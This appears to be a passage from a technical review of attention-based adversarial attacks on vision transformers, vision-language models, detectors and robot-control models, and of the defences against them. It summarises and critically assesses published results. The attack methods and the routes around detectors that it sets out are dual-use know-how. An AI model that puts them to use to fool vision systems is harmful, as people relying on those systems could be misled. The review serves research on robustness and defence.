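| Version of the attack | Steps | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| With attention weights | 100 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 50.9 |
| With dissimilar features | 100 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| With both | 100 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 76.6 | 54.2 |
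| Basic | 150 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| With both | 150 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| With both, attention weights recomputed | 150 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 56.4 |

Using attention weights alone changed the results by −0.5 to +2.5 points, and with 500 samples per task, most of these differences could be noise. Steering towards dissimilar features helped more consistently. Recomputing the attention weights once during the attack made them more useful, adding 5.2 points on TextVQA.

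Mei and colleagues recompute the weights because attention drifts towards the background and distracting objects during the attack, so the original weights become outdated. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test a version that switches to other weights without using attention, so simply changing the weights partway through might account for some of the gain.

How far an attack moves attention is a poor measure of how much it harms the model's performance. In the example maps, an earlier attack on the class token's output concentrated attention on small regions, while PA-Attack left it spread more broadly over the main subject. Yet PA-Attack reduced LLaVA's scores on five tasks by an average of 79.0% with a perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with 54.5% for the earlier attack.

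The attack was much weaker against newer models. Even with changes of up to 8/255, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about real-world scenes fell only from 73.3% to 57.0%. The attack also tends to fail when the language model can answer without the image. For example, a model asked about the colour of a zebra may answer "black and white" however badly the attack has damaged the image tokens.

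### Perturbing regions in sequence

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to choose pixels instead of tokens. The attack tries to make a model describe an image with text the attacker chose. It can change each pixel by at most 16/255, so changes to an unimportant region are wasted. It alters one region after another, starting with those that receive the most attention.

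Kwak and colleagues used attention from the language model rather than the image encoder. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the original image and averaged the attention from the generated words to each image token, over all heads of one layer. They chose the layer where a region's attention best predicted how much a small change to that region affected the attack's objective. Attention and this effect were positively correlated in most layers of the three models they examined.

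The table shows the share of 1,000 images on which the attack succeeded. A language model judged success by comparing the new description with the chosen text. M-Attack, an earlier method, picks random local regions throughout.

| Regions altered | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of high-attention regions | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Sequence of random regions | 47.2% | 62.9% |
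| Sequence of low-attention regions | 46.2% | 60.5% |
| One high-attention region | 31% | – |
| M-Attack | 36% | 57% |

On Gemini, the full method beat M-Attack by about 16 points, but using a sequence of random regions was enough to gain 11 of them. Attention added less than 5 points on Gemini and about 2 on Qwen. The regions grow at each stage, so the three sequences may overlap towards the end, which would make attention look less useful than it is.

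The attack succeeded less often when it was restricted to a single high-attention region than when it worked through random regions, averaging 35% rather than 49% over four target models. Kwak and colleagues explain that the restricted attack keeps changing a region whose influence has already diminished, while the other regions still support the original description.

### Where the released attention goes

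Kwak and colleagues also tested whether the attention a region loses is redistributed as expected under softmax. If only the logits inside the region change, attention on every other token should grow by the same factor, according to the redistribution formula. They altered the hotspot, their term for the tenth of the image with the most attention, and measured the average attention per patch before and after. The values are in thousandths of the total attention on the image.

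| Region | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot (top 10% of patches) | 6.84 | 3.45 | 0.50 |
| Next 10% | 1.74 | 2.49 | 1.43 |
| Remaining 80% | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.28 |

The map has 576 patches, so the hotspot's share fell from about 39% to 20%. The formula predicts that the shares of all other patches grow by a factor of (1 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.3. The actual factors lie on either side of this value, so the formula describes the averages fairly well.

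The next 10% gained more than predicted, possibly because the formula holds for a single head while the measurements average over heads. Heads that had most of their attention on the hotspot redistribute the most, and if those heads also attend strongly to the next 10%, that region gains more than the formula predicts for an average head. The perturbation may also have changed logits outside the hotspot.

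Each patch in the next 10% gained about 2.5 times as much attention as a patch in the remaining 80%. Kwak and colleagues take this as a reason to attack the next most attended regions afterwards. But the remaining 80% contains eight times as many patches, so it received roughly three quarters of the released attention.

The correlations are harder to interpret. Kwak and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the predicted and actual average change over all patches outside the hotspot, and about zero for an attack on random regions. Both correlations should be perfect if they were calculated as described. The weights sum to 1, so the other patches must gain whatever weight the attacked region loses, and the formula predicts exactly that total. The published values must therefore come from a different calculation, perhaps one that pools the two outer regions.

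The separate correlations, 0.36 for the next 10% and 0.70 for the remaining 80%, are more informative. The second is partly an arithmetic effect, because that region holds most of the attention outside the hotspot. The formula predicts the direction of the shift well, but only roughly predicts how much a given region gains in a given image.

### Hiding a region from the model

Other attacks explicitly aim to shift attention. *VIP* tries to hide an object from a vision-language model, for example to protect someone's privacy, while keeping the rest of the image usable. It alters the image to reduce the attention that the object's patches receive from all tokens, summed over the heads of one or more layers of the image encoder. It can also shorten the patches' value vectors, which should have the same effect.

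The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose main object the models had recognised. The table shows how often each model still answered yes when asked whether the object was in the picture.

| Vision-language model | Layers attacked | Attention only | Value vectors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1 | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| Instruct-BLIP | 24 | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| BLIP2-T5 | 24 | 14.1% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

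In LLaVA, nearly all of the attack's effect came from reducing attention. In Instruct-BLIP, reducing attention had no further effect once the attack had shortened the value vectors. The number of attacked layers may explain the difference. In the first layer, a patch's value vector still depends directly on its own pixels. The attack on LLaVA's value vectors mostly blurred the object, and the model could often still recognise it.

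The relative weight of the two aims hardly mattered. For Instruct-BLIP, weighting the value vectors a tenth as heavily as attention lowered detection from 28.6% to 10.1%, and raising their weight fiftyfold changed the rate little. *VIP* attributes this to softmax, which probably makes the gradients of the attention weights much smaller than those of the value vectors. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the same imbalance in image classifiers.

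These changes can be visible in flat areas of an image, because the main experiments set no limit on their size. With a limit of 20/255, Instruct-BLIP still detected 39.6% of the objects and BLIP2-T5 detected 30.8%.

Attacking more layers eventually made the attack weaker. BLIP2-T5 detected 6.1% of the objects when the attack covered 24 layers of the encoder but 65.4% when it covered 32. *VIP* suggests that tokens in the deepest layers no longer correspond to their original patches. In the average attention maps, tokens attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours up to about layer 24 and more widely after that. However, the images from the 32-layer attack were almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.984 (1 means no difference), so the optimisation may instead have stalled before it changed the images enough.

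### Moving attention from a lesion to the background

In medical images, the region that should decide the answer is often small and well defined. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) leaves that region untouched and alters only the background to try to produce a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The background changes imitate the features of an image that contains a false finding. A second part of the objective moves attention from the diagnostic region to the altered background.

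The attention measure is the average weight between text and image tokens in the last layer that combines them. If F is the attention mass on the diagnostic region and B the mass on the background, the attack minimises log F − log B. For a single head, a given increase in the background's logits then lowers this loss by the same amount however little attention the background has at the start, as in Attention-Fool.

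Ghosh and colleagues removed the attention part and compared the results on three models. A language model scored how far the diagnosis had changed, with penalties for answers that named the wrong type of image or included irrelevant material.

| Model | Without the attention part | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

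The attention part helped far more here than attention did in PA-Attack or in the choice of regions, perhaps partly because the background contained something for the model to detect. The false content also mattered. The score on Qwen fell to 0.47 when Ghosh and colleagues used only the image half of that content, and to 0.62 when they used only the text half.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of attention. Adding the attention part of the attack also lowered the similarity between the altered and original images from 0.88 to 0.85, so the full attack changed the images slightly more. The scores also measure diagnoses rather than attention, so they don't show whether the images that misled a model were the ones where its attention moved most.

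### Disturbing attention in object detectors

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disturbing attention can make a detector fail without a visible patch. Lovisotto and colleagues had nearly disabled DETR by drawing attention to one token, but their method needs such a patch. The newer attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255. Its objective uses only the attention of tokens inside detected objects, usually in the last encoder layer, and not the detector's output.

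The attack pushes the attention logits of these tokens towards one of four patterns. The table gives mean average precision on COCO for DETR and for DINO, a newer detector with deformable attention. This DINO is unrelated to the self-supervised DINO.

| Aim of the change | DETR | DINO detector |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Equal attention to all positions | 0.97 | 4.73 |
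| Reversed order of attention | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Most attention to the least attended position | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Shuffled attention | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Detection errors (AFOG, an earlier attack) | 4.1 | 7.3 |

All four patterns almost eliminated detection in DETR and did more damage than an attack aimed at the detector's output. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure, since the result hardly depends on how they disturb it.

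The experiment doesn't establish this, because the attack can change attention only by changing the pixels. The altered pixels pass through the CNN or other network in front of the encoder, so they change the tokens' content as well as their queries and keys. Pushing the logits far from their normal values in any direction may require large changes to that content, and this damage could be what prevents detection. Random noise is a weak control for this, since it doesn't push the features in a consistent direction.

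The features seem to matter. Equal attention in one layer should not alone erase an object, because the residual connection preserves each token's earlier content. Equal attention is even milder in the DINO detector, where each token would still take information from the few positions it has selected. Yet the attack cut the detector's precision from 56.8 to 4.73. Running the detector on the altered image with its attention weights fixed at their original values would show how much damage remains without the change in attention. The reverse test would combine the original image with the disturbed weights.

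The attack succeeded in every layer of DETR's encoder. When Jayasundara and colleagues targeted a single layer, precision was between 0.97 and 7.36. It was lowest when they targeted the last layer, whose output goes directly to the part of the model that draws the boxes. Targeting all six layers gave a precision of 1.03.

They also compared objectives that use the logits, before the softmax, with objectives that use the attention weights, after it. When the attack aimed for equal attention, it left a precision of 0.97 using the logits and 7.96 using the attention weights. When it aimed for reversed attention, the values were 1.28 and 7.45. This supports Lovisotto and colleagues' argument that an attacker who wants to change attention should target the logits.

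### Blocking gradients through attention

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* that the gradients of attention hinder transfer attacks. Their method, Pay No Attention, treats the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient of each head's output, which leaves only the value term. The weights still scale the changes in the value vectors, so a patch with a weight of 0.6 influences the gradient more than one with a weight of 0.01. The method therefore uses the model's existing attention without trying to shift it.

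Wei and colleagues used ViT-Base to compute altered images, changing brightness by up to 16 levels out of 255, and tested them on other models. The table gives the average success rates. Of the other two components, one randomly selects the patches to alter at each step, and the other rewards larger changes overall.

| Attack | Vision transformers | CNNs | CNNs trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
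| Basic | 26.97% | 10.63% | 5.50% |
| Basic, attention gradients blocked | 42.47% | 18.75% | 10.97% |
| With the other two components | 48.82% | 24.55% | 14.67% |
| With all three | 59.15% | 36.23% | 23.87% |

Blocking the attention gradients raised the attack's success rate against all three kinds of target, with or without the other components. (The paper's introduction gives 29.92% instead of 26.97% for the basic attack on vision transformers, which would make the gain about 12.6 points instead of 15.5.) Wei and colleagues also divided the 12 layers into three groups and blocked the gradients in every combination of groups. Success was highest with all three groups blocked and lowest with none.

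These gains are surprising given the small attention term that Lovisotto and colleagues measured in single layers, but a small effect in each layer can add up when the gradient passes back through 12 of them.

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that attention is highly specific to each model, so an attack that exploits it overfits to the model used to create the attack. The other is that following attention makes the changes in different patches depend on one another, and earlier work on CNNs had found that attacks with this kind of dependence transfer less well. Both explanations fit their success rates, which therefore give no reason to prefer either.

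Wei and colleagues also tested an older attack that uses a heat map to find the important regions and destroy their features. It succeeded in only 1% to 4% of cases against vision transformers, compared with 20% to 35% for the basic attack. They infer that the decisive regions differ greatly between vision transformers. The result is weaker evidence about attention than it seems, because the heat map comes from Grad-CAM. The attack was also designed for CNNs, so it may have done much worse than the basic attack simply because it is unsuited to vision transformers.

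### Whether attention can guide an attack on another model

The success of Pay No Attention shows that the detailed gradients of one model's attention are a poor guide to fooling another model. Attention may still play a part when the target fails. The altered tokens have new queries and keys, so the target's attention may change a great deal even though the attacker never aimed at it.

Less detailed information about attention seems to transfer better. Kwak and colleagues took their map from Qwen3-VL-8B and used it to attack models from other companies. It worked better than maps from two versions of LLaVA on all five commercial targets, and averaging the three maps did not help. The source models ranked in the same order by how well their attention predicted the effect of small changes. However, the advantage over random regions was small, which limits how much any map can contribute.

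The attention part of the medical attack also improved results on models that were not used to compute the images. Different models may match words to image regions in similar ways, because a question about a diagnosis should direct any competent model to the lesion. Attention between patches inside an encoder has no such common reference and depends on the architecture. Wei and colleagues attacked a particularly varied set of architectures, including models with few class tokens or none.

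The results for detectors fit this explanation less neatly, because the attack on them used attention between image tokens and still transferred. Jayasundara and colleagues computed altered images on DETR and tested them on a DINO detector, then did the reverse. Lower detector precision means a stronger attack.

| Direction | Attack on attention | AFOG |
|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO detector | 12.19 | 17.81 |
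| DINO detector to DETR | 12.35 | 13.20 |

Without an attack, the precision is 49.2 for this DINO detector and 42.1 for DETR. The attack on attention thus transferred better than the attack on detection errors, even though the two detectors compute attention differently. But both first process the image with a ResNet-50 CNN. If the attack does much of its damage in the CNN's features, it could transfer even if the two attention mechanisms have nothing in common.

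The attacker's goal also affects how useful attention is. Kwak and colleagues wanted a particular description, not just any error, and gained little from high-attention regions. This fits *GeoThreat*'s argument about attacks that seek a chosen wrong answer. The medical attack also sought a particular kind of answer but gained much more from attention. It put the false evidence in the background and then moved attention there, instead of looking for the decisive patches on the original map.

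## Defences that treat high attention as a warning sign

If an adversarial patch must draw attention to do harm, a defender can suppress tokens with unusually high attention or limit how much attention any token can receive. With such a limit, even a patch that matches every query contributes only a modest share of the output. Both defences are plausible because Fu and colleagues and Lovisotto and colleagues built successful attacks that capture attention.

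In *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) present ARMOR, a defence that uses abnormal attention patterns to detect adversarial patches and then masks them. They report that it correctly detects more than 95% of adversarial patches. They also observe that these patches are active in only a few layers, so a detector that averages attention over all layers would dilute the signal.

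### Evidence that attention causes the vulnerability

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT-Small with a ResNet-50 that they trained in the same way. The models are similar in size and in accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs (79.9% and 78.8%). Gu and colleagues damaged some of the 16 by 16 pixel patches in each image, using either 15 kinds of natural corruption or adversarial pixels. The fooling rate is the share of images that a model gets wrong after the damage, counting only images that both models had classified correctly.

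| Damage | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of 96 squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption of all 196 squares | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| One adversarial square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Two adversarial squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Gu and colleagues attribute both differences to attention. In their example rollout maps, DeiT attends less to naturally corrupted squares and more to adversarial ones.

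Their measurements of this effect use gradients instead of attention. An adversarial square covering 0.51% of the image contained 1.98% of the total gradient for the correct category in DeiT-Small and 0.42% in ResNet-50. But the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the square in only 8.3% of cases, so a defence that removed the most sensitive spot would usually have missed it.

Comparing other architectures gives more direct evidence. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same kind of squares but combines them without attention, and its fooling rate was 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. These results support attention as the cause, although the models differ in other ways. For example, MLP-Mixer has no class token.

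### Shifting the patch off the grid

Gu and colleagues also moved finished adversarial patches to other positions in the same image and measured the fooling rate again.

| Shift in one direction | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 18.19% |

Moving the patch by a single pixel destroyed nearly all of its effect. Moving it by 16 pixels, exactly onto the next square, restored part of the effect in the transformers. Gu and colleagues explain that a patch aligned with a square can still mislead attention.

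The one-pixel result alone is weak evidence about attention, because patches made for ResNet-50 also stopped working. The partial recovery at 16 pixels depends on how the transformer divides the image into tokens, but an aligned patch reproduces both the original token's content and its ability to attract queries, so either could explain the recovery.

Misalignment is also a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions, usually covering parts of four squares, the fooling rate for DeiT-Small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%.

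### Smoothed attention

To stop one patch from dominating, Gu and colleagues divide the attention logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ/T).

Suppose 196 tokens have equal logits and one patch's logit is 7.5 higher. The patch receives 90% of the attention at T = 1 and 62% at T = 1.3. An attacker who can raise the difference in logits from 7.5 to 9.75 restores the patch's 90% share at T = 1.3. Smoothing therefore makes attention harder to capture but sets no fixed limit on how much one patch can receive.

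Without smoothing, one adversarial square fooled DeiT-Small on 61.5% of images and DeiT-Tiny on 63.3%. Gu and colleagues tested temperatures up to 1.3 and report that smoothing made both models more robust and rarely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. They plot the results after smoothing but don't state the values. The improvement was tiny for Swin, as one would expect if a single patch cannot capture its attention.

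They take the improvement as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability, but their description of the test doesn't make clear whether they optimised the patches with smoothing switched on. If they optimised them for the original model instead, the patches might have failed on the smoothed one simply because the model had changed, and the improvement would be weaker evidence about attention.

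Smoothing could also make DeiT less robust to natural corruption. A token whose logit is 3 below the others normally counts 5% as much as each of them, but at T = 1.3 it counts 10% as much. This extra weight should hurt DeiT if it withstands corruption by ignoring damaged patches, as Gu and colleagues argue.

### Training a model to spread its attention

*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a model is easier to attack when its attention is concentrated on few tokens. The method finds defects in product photographs and abnormalities in medical scans. The attacks considered in the paper change every pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, so they are not adversarial patches.

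The argument concerns how much an attacker must change the inputs of an attention layer to produce a chosen change in its outputs. Suppose two tokens each give 0.55 of their attention to themselves and 0.45 to the other, these weights stay fixed, and the value vectors equal the tokens. To raise one output by 1 and lower the other by 1, the attacker must raise one input by 10 and lower the other by 10. If each token attended only to itself, changes of 1 would be enough. Spreading attention averages the inputs, so differences between them largely cancel.

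In the general case, the required input change depends on the inverse of the attention matrix S, or its pseudo-inverse if S has no inverse. The largest eigenvalue of S is 1, so the eigenvalues of its inverse have absolute value at least 1. Nafez and colleagues conclude that spread-out attention typically forces the attacker to make larger changes.

The derivation covers a single attention layer and omits the residual connection and the feed-forward block. It also gives an upper bound on the input change, whereas proving that an attack is difficult would require a lower bound. In the two-token example, raising both outputs by 1 takes an input change of 1, however the tokens spread their attention. The protection therefore does not cover attacks that push all tokens in the same direction. The concentrated case in the argument, where each token attends to itself, differs from an attack in which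 all tokens attend to one patch.

Nafez and colleagues tested the idea on brain scans. They sorted the images into five groups by attention degree, the average number of tokens that each token attends to in the last layer. Attacks caused a smaller loss of accuracy in locating tumours in the groups with a higher degree. This held for both an ordinary model and one trained on attacked images, but it is a correlation, and the images in the groups may differ in other ways.

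In a stronger test, Nafez and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards raising the smallest attention weights, which pushes attention towards an even spread. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Images | Unaltered: without term | Unaltered: with term | Attacked: without term | Attacked: with term |
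|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (products) | 89.3% | 88.1% | 60.7% | 71.1% |
| VisA (products) | 90.1% | 88.5% | 62.9% | 74.3% |
| BTAD (products) | 88.6% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| BraTS2021 (brain scans) | 95.2% | 94.3% | 72.0% | 81.0% |

The attention term raised results under attack by about 8 to 11 points and lowered results on unaltered images by 1 to 3 points. Giving it five times the weight made both results worse on MVTec AD. All these models had trained on attacked images. When Nafez and colleagues left out that training but kept the attention term, the AUROC on attacked MVTec images was only 12.9%. Spreading attention therefore helped a model that was already fairly robust but gave almost no protection by itself.

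### Finding unusual tokens without attention

*STRAP-ViT* describes adversarial patches as hijacking attention, but its detector examines the tokens before the first attention layer and does not measure attention. The detector applies a softmax to each token's entries to get a probability distribution, then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and the average one for the same position in clean images. It selects the two to eight tokens with the highest divergence. The defence then alters these tokens with a random combination of three operations, which limit the vector's length, shrink and shift it, or pass it through a softmax.

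The table gives ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images is 80.5% without the defence and 80.1% with it.

| Attack and patch width | No defence | *STRAP-ViT* |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch, 40 pixels | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Adversarial Patch, 50 pixels | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LAVAN, 50 pixels | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA, 50 pixels | 12.9% | 76.1% |

If these figures are right, a defender can find many patches from their content alone, before they draw any attention. But the figures may be unreliable, because in a further test with several patches per image, three of the four rows repeat the GDPA results digit for digit, and one accuracy in the DINOv2 tests is reported as 100.3%.

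The number of altered tokens also conflicts with the stated rule that they must cover at least half of the patch. The test with two 40×40-pixel patches altered only four tokens, which contain 1,024 pixels, while the patches contain 3,200. Either covering about a third of the patches is enough or the description is incomplete.

*STRAP-ViT* also considers an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image and optimises the patch to survive the three operations. This attack reduced accuracy by at most 15% compared with unaltered images. The result is encouraging, but it covers one form of adaptive attack, and another might reduce accuracy further.

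### Locating the patch by gradients and then masking attention

A defender can check a robot's camera image against data that a patch cannot alter. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses readings from the sensors in the robot's joints. The joint positions, the robot's known shape and the camera's calibration together determine where the arm should appear in the image.

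The defence compares this expected position with the tokens whose features look like the robot. It learns in advance how the features of robot and background tokens vary in clean images, and gives each token k a share πₖ of the total "robot-likeness". The inconsistency score is

D = √(Σₖ πₖ dₖ²),

where dₖ is the distance from token k to the nearest token that should show the robot. If half of the robot-likeness lies in the right place and half lies 6 units away, D is √(0.5 × 36), or about 4.2.

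When D exceeds a threshold, the defence computes the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image. The regions with the largest gradients contribute most to the inconsistency, so the defence uses gradients rather than attention weights to locate the patch. It excludes the area where the arm should be, then masks the highest-ranked tokens one at a time until D falls below the threshold or a fixed number of tokens is reached. Masking sets a token's logits to minus infinity in every attention layer of the image encoder, so no other token can take information from it.

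Wang and colleagues compared their detector with ARMOR on two robot-control models. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing attacked images from clean ones and the share of tasks the robot completed, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. EDPA, the attack by Xu and colleagues, has no attention term in its objective. The phantom attack adds a picture of a second robot arm.

| Model and attack | ARMOR: AUROC | New detector: AUROC | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with new defence |
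|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 0.954 | 0.992 | 2% | 62% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0% | 62% |
| OpenVLA, phantom | 0.509 | 0.974 | 4% | 60% |
| π₀, VLA-Hijack | 0.921 | 0.998 | 21% | 89% |
| π₀, EDPA | 0.513 | 0.998 | 82% | 92% |
| π₀, phantom | 0.477 | 0.950 | 45% | 83% |

When there is no attack, OpenVLA completes 68% of the tasks and π₀ about 92%, whether or not the defence is used. ARMOR, the attention-based detector, worked well against some attacks but no better than guessing against others. A second robot arm looks natural, and apparently it can mislead the model without causing the attention pattern that ARMOR detects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARMOR, which was designed for image classifiers and has no access to the joint sensors.

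On a real robot, an adversarial patch reduced successful trials from 19 to 5 out of 20, and the defence raised them to 16. Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector by including D in the attack's objective. The detector still found the patch when D had a small weight. Larger weights helped the patch evade detection but eventually made it no more harmful than random noise. They ran this test on one model and one group of tasks. They also note that the defence may miss attacks that change the model's perception of an object but not of the robot.

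### Adversarial decoys

*Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against using high attention to locate a patch. It studies defences that suppress tokens with abnormally high attention. In tests on ImageNet with several vision transformers and attacks, a separate region of the image could hold the highest attention while the region causing the error kept much of its effect. The paper concludes that the amount of attention is a fundamentally limited indicator of which region is responsible.

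The result shows a gap in the original reasoning, because a patch may need a lot of attention to do harm without needing more than every other region. In the collaborative attack of Alam and colleagues, too, one patch redirected attention to another. A region may therefore receive high attention during an attack without being its cause.

The finding applies most directly to defences that rank tokens by attention. Smoothed attention doesn't need to locate the patch, and *STRAP-ViT* uses a different signal, so each would need its own test. The use of decoys also doesn't show whether the harmful region still works through attention.

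Suppressing or removing every high-attention token could reduce accuracy even on unaltered images. High-norm tokens draw strong attention in these images too, and Jiang and colleagues found that OpenCLIP depends on them. Defences that do this therefore also need testing on unaltered images.

A high detection rate against existing patches is weak evidence that a detector will catch patches made to evade it. A defender has to assume that the attacker knows the method and can optimise against it, as Wang and colleagues did with their inconsistency score. Tests of an attention-based defence should include attacks in which the harmful region is not the most attended one.

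A defence can also work without locating the patch. *PatchCensor* (2021) masks attention to each possible patch position in turn and compares the resulting predictions. If the patch is no larger than assumed, at least one mask blocks it completely, and that prediction cannot depend on the patch. When all the predictions agree, the patch cannot have changed the answer, however much attention it or any other region received. The method needs an additional prediction for every mask and cannot verify an answer if any of the predictions differ.
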